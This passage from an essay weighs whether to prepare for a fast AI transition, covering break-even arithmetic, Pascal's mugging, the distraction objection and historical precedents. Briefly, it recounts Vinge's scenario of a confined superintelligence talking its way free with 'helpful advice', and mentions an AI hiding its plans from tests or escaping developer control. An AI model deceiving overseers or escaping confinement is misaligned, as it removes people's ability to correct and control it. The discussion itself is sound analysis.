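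The economist Noah Smith, in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, gives a reason to doubt that the effects will be so large. By July 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, yet most people still commuted, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Some people blame regulation and other bottlenecks for the limited change, while others suspect that extra intelligence is worth less and less. If the second group is right, the case for expecting such large effects is much weaker. But daily life in 2026 is weak evidence about a later stage in which AI could do research and physical work without people.

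Whether people can reverse the effects matters as much as how large the effects are, because people can reasonably delay preparing if they can repair the damage afterwards. Wood thinks they could not repair it, and later wrote that "once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone".

He supports the third premise with the example of climate change, which people knew about for decades before they did much about it. Suppose an international inspection system takes six years to negotiate and build, and clear signs of a fast transition appear only two years in advance. Work on the system would have to begin four years before the signs appear. Waiting for them would mean having no inspections in place when the transition happens.

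The fourth premise is true of only some of Wood's 21 principles, which cover the choice of goals, the design of products, responsible development and enforcement. Wood says the principles would be worth adopting for biotechnology and nanotechnology even if general AI were far away. Many would take little effort, such as asking whether a goal is desirable and inviting outsiders to review a plan. Others would be very burdensome. "Reject opacity", taken literally, would rule out all the leading AI systems, since their developers cannot fully explain how the systems reach their answers. Another principle would have developers halt if they could not uphold the rest.

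### The forecast and its enthusiasts

Many people have heard of the singularity mainly as a promise of immortality, and dismiss it for that reason. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was a religious vision, not a scientific one, and the novelist Ken MacLeod has called it "the rapture for nerds".

Wood partly agrees. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow* uses the term "Singularity Shadow" for the hype and wishful thinking around the idea. Some enthusiasts name a date, which Wood compares to Bible scholars' calculations that the rapture would come in 1843. Others are certain that everything will turn out well, oversell a company or method, avoid talking about risks, oppose all regulation or neglect nearer problems. Wood complains that critics notice these faults and wrongly conclude that the whole subject shares them.

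He is right that this doesn't follow. Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on algorithms, chips and experiments, not on whether anyone hopes to live for ever. The same person can even make the forecast at one time hoping it comes true and at another hoping it doesn't. As Thorstad recounts, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and called reaching it as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life". He soon began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and became one of the best-known people warning of that danger.

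A forecaster's hopes matter when listeners have to take the forecaster's word. If someone would predict a singularity whatever the evidence, the prediction isn't evidence for or against one. Wood describes people who want a singularity to come in time to cure the diseases of old age that would otherwise kill them, and others who have products to sell. Both groups have a motive to give early dates and play down the dangers.

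Forecasts need checking even when the forecaster has a good reputation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Bill Gates once said nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. Kurzweil also rated his own predictions highly, but independent graders rated them much lower. Wood's claims need checking too. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) accused a sceptical book of encouraging a "disastrously complacent attitude", but this strong language is not evidence that the book was wrong.

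### A break-even example

The four premises leave out whether preparation would work. Suppose a fast transition might cause a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. A programme that costs $100 billion would reduce the loss by 1 per cent, or $1 trillion. It pays if the loss has more than a 10 per cent chance of happening, because 10 per cent of $1 trillion is $100 billion. In general, the break-even probability is

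p = C / (e × L)

where *C* is the cost of the programme, *L* is the loss and *e* is the share of the loss that the programme prevents.

If the programme cut the loss by only 0.1 per cent, it would never save more than its $100 billion cost. Even if the loss were certain, the programme would only break even.

| Share of the loss prevented | Saving if the loss happens | Chance of the loss needed to break even |
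|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| 2% | $2 trillion | 5% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 10% |
| 0.5% | $500 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 100% |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | cannot break even |

Doubling the effect of a programme improves the case for it as much as doubling the probability of the loss. People argue far more about the probability, though the effect may be more uncertain. A well-informed person might put the chance of the loss between 3 and 30 per cent, a tenfold range. An untested programme might prevent between 0.01 and 1 per cent of the loss, a hundredfold range. Finding out how well the programme works could then change the decision more than another forecast would.

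A small trial can therefore be worth a lot. Suppose the loss has a 15 per cent chance of happening, and the $100 billion programme is equally likely to prevent 1 per cent of it or nothing. The expected saving is $75 billion, so paying for the programme immediately would lose $25 billion on average. If a $1 billion trial could first show whether the programme works, the sponsors would pay for the full programme only half the time and would gain $24 billion on average. The sponsors need enough time to run the trial, which is a reason to begin early and cheaply.

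Side benefits lower the break-even probability. If the programme produced $60 billion of other benefits whatever happened, for instance by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, its net cost would be $40 billion. It would then break even at a probability of 40 per cent if it prevented 0.1 per cent of the loss, and at 4 per cent if it prevented 1 per cent.

These calculations use the chance of the loss, which is smaller than the chance of a fast transition. The earlier example with three invented explanations gave a 43 per cent chance that AI would do nearly all the research at a leading company by the end of 2030. If a quarter of such transitions caused the loss, its chance would be about 11 per cent, and the programme that prevents 1 per cent would just cover its cost. If only a tenth caused it, a programme would have to prevent at least 2.3 per cent to break even. A programme that breaks even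 may still not be the best use of the money, since spending it on harms already happening might do more good.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some people think $100 trillion is far too low an estimate of the loss, because they fear human extinction. A larger loss would lower the break-even probability. If the loss were a million times larger, a programme that prevented 1 per cent of it would break even at a probability of one in ten million.

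Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward so large that giving him the wallet has the higher expected value. Something must be wrong with a method that justifies paying every such stranger. Critics say that people who want to prepare for a singularity are using the same method.

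The break-even example avoids this problem because it uses a moderate loss and a probability of 10 per cent, far higher than the chance that a typical house burns down this year. The problem arises when the case for preparing relies on large stakes to make up for a probability that nobody can estimate. If the chance of a disaster were one in ten million, nobody could tell whether a programme would slightly reduce that chance or slightly increase it, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. A reasonable rule is to act only on probabilities that someone can defend with evidence, and to check that the case for preparing still holds when the loss is moderate.

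This reply fails if the true probability is tiny. Thorstad thinks people should give an explosion low credence until they have much stronger evidence for it. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how low. At 5 per cent, a $100 billion programme would have to prevent 2 per cent of the loss to justify its cost. At one in a million, the expected loss would be only $100 million, so the programme would cost far more than it saved even if it prevented the entire loss.

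Thorstad's doubts apply more to some kinds of fast transition than to others. A century of technological progress in ten years could cause large losses without any machine vastly more intelligent than people. His own policy example also allows for some preparation. He writes that if the singularity hypothesis were correct, windfall clauses, under which a technology company agrees to share extreme profits, would deserve enormous effort immediately. If progress is slower, he still considers them important, but less urgent.

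### False alarms and bad rules

If a programme prepares for a loss that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, nine times out of ten the loss will not happen. The decision to prepare may still have been right, but many people will see it as a false alarm and may ignore the next warning.

If every false alarm did $50 billion of damage to later efforts, the break-even probability for a programme that prevents 1 per cent of the loss would rise from 10 to about 14 per cent. This cost should make people somewhat more reluctant to raise an alarm, but it would have to be much larger to rule out acting on a substantial risk.

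Advocates can also reduce the harm from a missed forecast by giving probabilities instead of a single date, as Wood recommends. If nothing has happened by 2031, that alone does not refute a forecast of "10 per cent by 2030". This protects bad forecasters as well as honest ones, so the only fair test is to grade many of their forecasts together.

In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith told Shapira that AI safety advocates had achieved nothing with policymakers because they talked to them as if posting on an internet forum. Smith takes the danger seriously, and had come on the programme to explain why he had sharply raised his estimate of it. If he is right, the way advocates present their case may hurt them as much as their failed predictions do.

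Alarmed governments might also pass bad laws. Wood admits that politicians often regulate technology badly, but points to rules that made cars safer, required dairies to pasteurize milk, and removed lead from petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals from aerosols. In most of these cases, people could already see or measure some of the harm. A rule is easier to get wrong when nobody has yet observed the danger.

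Suppose a $100 billion regulatory programme has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the loss by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by 1 per cent. On average it prevents 0.2 per cent of the loss, so it breaks even only if the loss has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The risk of increasing the loss is a good reason to prefer rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and measures that are easy to undo.

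### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

The effects of superintelligence may be impossible to foresee. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, likens people wondering about these effects to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills in 2025. If people today know as little as those ants, they can only guess which preparations would help.

The comparison works better for life after a singularity than for the years leading up to it. Ants had no say in how humans evolved, but people decide how to train AI systems, how to test them and who may use them. People can also prepare without knowing exactly what will happen, just as a hospital keeps a generator without predicting what will cause the next power cut. Some of Wood's principles call for this kind of preparation, including "promote resilience" and "anticipate fat tails" (allow for extreme outcomes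 that happen more often than a bell curve would suggest).

Thorstad raises a more practical version of the objection. If powerful AI is a long way off, safety work on present systems may not apply to it, just as methods designed for older, logic-based programs might be largely irrelevant to neural networks. Later generations would also know more, have more money and perhaps face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

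Postponing some work makes sense if the transition is decades away, because later generations will know more about the systems involved and can still prepare. If the transition comes within a few years, the systems will probably resemble today's, and no later generation will have the chance to prepare. So even someone who expects a late transition should direct much of today's spending towards an early one, where it would make the most difference. The main exceptions are preparations that take decades and so have to start early anyway.

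Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, draws a related conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026 after METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. He thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long should the crucial events come in 2027, or if it has no fallback should they come later. A government that borrowed all it could for a crash programme in 2027 might have nothing left in 2035. Vinge evidently thought the slow case deserved attention too, since his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

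### Whether competition makes preparation futile

Vinge argued that if a singularity is possible, it will happen. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

Vinge also doubted the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion that people could make superintelligence safe by confining it or giving it rules. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, he argued, so competition would favour machines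 without them.

The argument about competition is convincing when one company or country acts alone, but it assumes that getting there first is an advantage. If nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it first, that country would gain nothing by winning. Governments that all believed this would have a reason to stop, provided they could check that the others had stopped too. But governments disagree about the danger, and the least worried can pressure the rest to keep up. Better evidence about the danger could reduce the pressure to race, so gathering it is one form of preparation.

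Vinge thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions of the Singularity because they would start it. He compared it to an avalanche, since even the largest begins with something small, and warned that in both cases it may not be clear which push is the right one.

Smith made a similar argument in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), where he wrote that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of its hands. He began with his pet rabbit, which had accidentally bitten his finger, and noted that a tiger would have killed him. The example also shows why early choices matter, since people can choose to live with a rabbit instead of a tiger.

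In November 2026, Smith applied the futility argument to proposals for slowing AI down. If AI sets off an intelligence explosion once it reaches a certain level of ability, slower progress will only delay the explosion. Halving the pace might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith thinks people could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not the complete halt needed to prevent an explosion. He also doesn't expect help from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks an explosion would immediately outpace that research, and the superintelligent AI would decide its own alignment.

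But nobody knows whether an explosion is possible, and Smith accepts that if progress stays steady, slowing down might let alignment research catch up. That possibility could justify a slowdown even if he is right about explosions. An explosion might also be less sudden than he assumes. In the earlier table, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency took about 38 months when returns to research were 1.2 and the first doubling took six months. And if AI systems take over alignment research, the result may depend on how honest and reliable people have made them by then.

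Smith also argues that an explosion might be no more dangerous than steady progress, which he expects to make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. If he is right, many preparations would be useful with or without an explosion, which strengthens the case for making them.

### What the extra time could be used for

Smith jokes that people could spend the extra two to five years with their loved ones and try some new restaurants. Even the break-even method would give this delay some value. If people weigh a loss 3 per cent less for each year it is delayed, putting off a $100 trillion loss by five years reduces its present cost by about 14 per cent, while the programme in the example prevented only 1 per cent. But a delay also postpones the benefits of AI, and some patients would die waiting for cures. The case for a delay therefore depends a good deal on what people do with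 it.

A slowdown adds more time the earlier it starts. Halving the pace doubles the time remaining, so it adds five years when the event is five years away but only one when it is a year away. If an essential preparation takes six years and the event is two years away, progress would have to slow to a third of its previous pace.

Zvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano would use the time to improve alignment and security, with a pause that lasts until both are in a much better state. Success would depend on that progress, not on whether the date had moved by two years or five. The pause would require some way to tell when the work was good enough. It would also require some assurance that competitors had paused too, which is a problem for any pacing proposal.

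Researchers could also use the time to better estimate the returns to research and how much AI researchers depend on experiments. If an explosion then looked unlikely, governments could relax some restrictions. Negotiators could use the same years to agree on inspections, which may be impossible to arrange in a hurry.

Some work would gain much less from a delay. Research on more advanced systems can't start until somebody builds them, so slowing development would delay that research too. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should be able to name the work that would fill the time and explain why people could do it with existing systems.

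## Dividing attention between present harms and future ones

Even a preparation that is worth its cost competes for money with help for people whom technology is already harming. The distraction objection is that concern about speculative future AI takes attention and resources away from harms happening now. People who raise it may still think the future is important, but believe that attention and money are limited and that frightening possibilities attract more than their share of both.

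### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann (2007) made a careful version of this objection before the current AI boom. *If and Then* criticized ethicists for debating technologies that did not exist, mainly ways of enhancing the human body and mind. He noticed that many of their arguments began with something merely possible and ended with a demand for immediate attention. For example, if scientists could stop people from ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version of the argument drops that condition and concludes that anyone who doubts today that such research will succeed is complicit in murder, although nobody has found a way to stop ageing.

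Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using electrodes in the brain to change patients' movements and moods. Deep brain stimulation can quickly relieve tremors or severe depression, but it also makes people depend on a device that somebody else might control. Nordmann thought this treatment needed ethicists' attention far more than mind-reading did. In his later essay on the singularity, he complained that dreams of an almost magical transformation were diverting public debate from problems that technology was already causing.

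Nordmann contrasted these debates with the response to global warming, in which politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it. He thought some people had reversed the burden of proof with AI. He quoted Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to plan for it.

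His argument applies less strongly to AI today than it did in 2007. He suggested that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that somebody is already funding research to bring it about. AI research automation passes this test, since OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher and METR has tried to measure how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work. The argument still applies to detailed debates about life after a singularity, where there is nothing yet to examine. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation as part of thinking about future technologies, provided people are clear about how little they know and don't call it applied ethics.

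### The harms critics want to put first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four researchers rejected the letter three days later in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

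They listed three harms that the letter had left out: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a few, the spread of synthetic text and images was reinforcing oppression and making information less trustworthy, and power was becoming concentrated in fewer hands. They said those suffering most included immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies had used, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They wanted companies to document their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their systems produce. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

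*Nature* took a similar position in an editorial that June. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints were that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and that it lets a small group of technologists and executives dominate the debate about risk and regulation.

Critics also point to other harms. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute cites an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in poorer countries bear harms that wealthy countries overlook, and mentions political misinformation in Kenya.

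The term "present harms" covers many different problems, and helping with one may do nothing for the others. For example, a law against faked videos does little for a worker traumatized by filtering AI output.

The objection combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. People worry less about present harms after hearing about future dangers.
2. Money and researchers go to future dangers that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
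3. Lawmakers do less about present harms because they are busy with future dangers.
4. Talk of future danger serves the interests of AI companies.

The first three can be false even though attention is limited. A newspaper article about superintelligence may replace one about football, and it may make readers more interested in facial recognition.

### What happens to public concern

Only the first claim has been tested in a large experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Each sample was balanced by ideology and sex, and nobody took part twice.

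Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

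The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some would probably appear true by chance.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
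| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
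| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one by a statistically significant amount. The seventh fell by 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missing the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. This fall is the experiments' best evidence of distraction, but it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of just one per category.

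Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, regardless of which headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes described the result cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments provide little evidence about funders and legislators, mainly because a participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending years among lobbyists and advisers who talk mostly about one kind of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez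 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. So someone who wants public support for preparing would often do better to start with a present harm.

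### What happens to money and researchers

Testing the second claim requires knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose donors give $100 million to research on superintelligence. Otherwise, $70 million would have gone to preventing pandemics, $20 million would have stayed in the bank and $10 million would have gone to research on AI discrimination. The grants have then displaced $10 million of work on present AI harms. This figure cannot be calculated from the total budgets of the two fields, even if those totals are accurate.

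Swoboda and colleagues, citing Grunewald (2023), report that AI ethics organizations kept receiving funding as concern about existential risk grew, and that public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, held steady or rose. This indirect evidence counts against a collapse in support for work on present harms. It doesn't rule out displacement, because support might have grown faster without competing concern about existential risk. The evidence also covers only the first months after ChatGPT made AI a major public issue.

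Companies' much larger investments in building AI are a separate matter. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Some critics blame part of this enthusiasm on talk of all-powerful machines. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for that and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, which seems right. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers have some reason to check their arguments carefully.

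Displacement is more plausible for researchers than for money. A new donor can add to total funding, but an engineer who spends the year studying how to control superintelligence can't spend the same year checking a welfare agency's software. How much this matters depends on what the engineer would have done instead, which may have been a job at an AI company.

The best test would be to follow particular funders and researchers over time. If a foundation cut its grants for discrimination research when it began funding work on extinction risk, that would be direct evidence of displacement. If both budgets grew, or the new money came from outside the field, the objection would be weaker.

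### What happens to laws

Warnings about extinction from AI have reached senior political leaders. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed several steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to such warnings (Fisher and Severini 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). The British government's AI Safety Summit that November also emphasized existential risk.

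In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and that it overlooked smaller, specialized systems that could be just as dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Fisher and Severini say that most policy debate concerns the immediate term, including how to monitor incidents and evaluate models.

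Swoboda and colleagues conclude that political leaders had not abandoned present harms. Their examples show that attention had not shifted completely by 2024, but they are less useful for detecting a partial shift. For example, legislators spent time on the California bill even though it failed. The bills Newsom signed also address only part of what the critics want, because rules on fake content do nothing about working conditions or who holds power. The examples end in 2024, so they can't show how lawmakers have divided their time since AI systems became far more capable.

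Opposition to regulating AI at all may be a bigger obstacle to laws on present harms and laws on future ones than competition between the two. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he revoked its provisions on both bias and extreme risks.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. But it also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe and that there were no early-warning indicators. This ranking is workable, because a government can give future harms low priority and still pay for a way to notice if that priority should change.

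### Who gains from talk of danger

Critics disagree about how these warnings are supposed to benefit the companies. The editors of *Nature* thought that describing AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes such warnings for different reasons, accused some chief executives of wanting regulation because expensive rules would protect them from start-ups and free software. Both could be right about different proposals, since voluntary promises cost every company little, while an expensive licensing system would hurt small companies most.

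Critics also care about who is spreading the warnings. An essay at Schneier on Security (2023) argues that a technology elite with enormous power over the conversation has amplified doomsday talk. *AI and the falling sky* points to the conflict of interest when the industry's leaders also lead the ethical debate about it.

There is evidence on the other side. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about safety risks. If the complaint is accurate, the company wanted less outside discussion of danger, at least when it couldn't control what people said. Many signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no company to promote.

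The distraction objection can also serve companies, which have a financial reason to call future systems a distraction if they expect a costly law about those systems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Before the British summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticized the focus on doomsday.

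A company can profit from a true warning as well as from a false one, so its profit motive doesn't show whether the danger is real. The motive does matter in deciding who should write the rules. Companies' private requests to legislators are better evidence of their interests than their public statements, so lobbying records would be a good place to look. If a company warns of extinction and then lobbies against binding inspections, that gives the critics' suspicion some support.

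### Causes and remedies in common

People who want to combine the two concerns often start from their common causes. If a company can release a system without letting outsiders examine it, nobody else may find out that it discriminates against women or that it helps people make weapons. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price makes a similar case for handling both together, and cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions about a technology now may heavily constrain later choices.

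Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that concentrating on present concerns would also counter the long-term risks. If so, people could address those risks without invoking superintelligence. The essay adds that a flawed and fairly stupid AI connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to cause disaster than a brilliant one.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the related argument that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, and that working on those failings is therefore enough. They reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also describe a case in which several research teams each act sensibly, but someone combines their results into something dangerous.

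Work on present harms overlaps only partly with work on future ones. Removing biased material from training data may make a hiring system fairer, but it would do little to stop a much more capable system from escaping its developers' control. A system could also pass a test for discrimination, which compares how it treats different groups, while concealing its plans.

### Small harms that add up

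Another way to join the two concerns is to question whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one decisive moment at which humanity fails. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), adds a second type, in which smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, accumulate until they pass critical thresholds. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present AI could make other dangers worse even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

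Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country faces one severe shock each decade, such as a pandemic or a war scare, and has a 99 per cent chance of recovering from each. Over a century, its chance of failing to recover at least once is about 10 per cent. If misinformation and distrust lowered the chance of recovery to 97 per cent, the country would hardly notice the difference in any one decade, but its chance of failing at least once in the century would rise to about 26 per cent.

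A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object to using it as the reason to help people. If present harms matter because they might add up to a catastrophe, then an injustice that affects only a few people and never spreads hardly matters. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the complaint that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The workers and migrants in DAIR's statement deserve help whether or not their troubles could contribute to a catastrophe.

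The accumulation argument also needs evidence. Kasirzadeh's thresholds are possible, but someone would have to say roughly where they are and how to tell that a society is approaching one. Otherwise, a sceptic could accuse her of the same leap from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticized. Her account does have an advantage over accounts of sudden catastrophe, because people can measure distrust, unemployment or the concentration of power as they develop.

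### How much proof to wait for

Price's main reply to *Nature* is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His slogan for this is "big bang, low bar". His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

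For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. This standard is hard to apply because he doesn't say whether the AI figure is meant per year, per system or for all time. A probability that low would also be impossible to estimate, which raises the difficulties of Pascal's mugging again. His slogan is more useful as a reason to investigate a danger than as a guide to how much to spend on it.

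Price's argument about proof has another problem as a reply to the distraction objection. Price compares emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Price concentrates on the harm of missing a real danger, but the critics' point is that a false alarm also does harm, because people who are suffering now go without help. Those who think the alarm diverts little help will accept weaker evidence than those who think it diverts a lot, so the argument about proof depends partly on how much help is actually diverted.

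The other side's strongest reply is about lead time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not get as long with AI. Nordmann praised the public for making sure that global warming was real before acting. There was time for that because the warming was slow. Waiting as long with AI could leave too little time for slow preparations such as an international inspection system. The critics can answer that this justifies an early start only on the slow preparations, which don't include most research on life with superintelligence.

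### Dividing a budget

How much the two camps disagree in practice depends on what they are choosing between. Suppose a government has $60 million a year to spend on five possible measures:

- **Incident reporting** would require companies to tell a public body when their systems cause harm.
- **Auditor access** would let independent experts examine systems and training data.
- **Discrimination testing** would check whether software used in hiring, lending or welfare treats some groups worse.
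- **Superintelligence research** would study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves.
- **Income support** would begin with a trial of payments to people who lose their jobs to AI.

The table gives invented scores for how much good each $10 million does.

| Measure | Cost | Points for present harms | Points for a fast transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 million | 6 | 5 |
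| Auditor access | $20 million | 4 | 5 |
| Discrimination testing | $30 million | 3 | 0 |
| Superintelligence research | $30 million | 0 | 3 |
| Income support (trial) | $30 million | 2 | 2 |

Incident reporting and auditor access rank above every other option whether someone cares only about present harms, only about future ones, or about both. Together they cost $30 million, so the two camps have no reason to disagree about how to spend that half of the budget.

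The government can fund only one of the remaining measures with the other $30 million. Someone who gives present harms more than two-thirds of the weight will choose discrimination testing, and someone who gives them less than a third will choose superintelligence research. Between those points, income support is the best choice because it serves both aims, although neither camp would put it first. A budget of $120 million would cover all five measures and end the disagreement.

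This budget could not fund a full programme of income support. Paying $1,000 a month to 100,000 people would cost $1.2 billion a year, twenty times the whole budget. Such a programme would compete with pensions, schools and tax cuts, and cancelling the superintelligence research would cover very little of its cost.

The scores also assume that the shared measures address both present and future harms, which depends on how lawmakers write them. If companies have to report only fatal incidents, a public body won't hear about thousands of unfair loan refusals. If auditors may inspect only the largest models, they won't see the small program that a city uses to decide who gets housing. Advocates of preparation who want the critics' support would have to make sure the rules cover such cases and pay for enough auditors to check them.

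The weights depend on values. The Stochastic Parrots group wants the people most affected by AI to have a say in such decisions, instead of leaving them to technology leaders and academics. Those people can also help set the scores because they know things such as which harms go unreported and why. People not yet born can't be consulted, so somebody has to represent them. Members of the public in Hoes and Gilardi's studies were more worried about immediate harms, so a government that consulted widely would probably give the present more weight than most forecasters of a singularity would. It would still have good reason to fund incident reporting and auditors first.

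## Learning from earlier attempts to prepare

Anyone who prepares for fast technological change assumes that acting early can change what happens. Four earlier attempts to prepare had very different results. Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret, biologists paused some genetic engineering, programmers fixed computer systems before the year 2000, and governments planned for pandemics before 2020. People still disagree about what would have happened without each of these efforts.

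### Secrecy about the chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who had recently escaped to England from the Nazis, started looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realized that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times as powerful as ordinary ones. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study by the researcher Katja Grace, points out that this was 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. (MIRI is the institute that Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute.)

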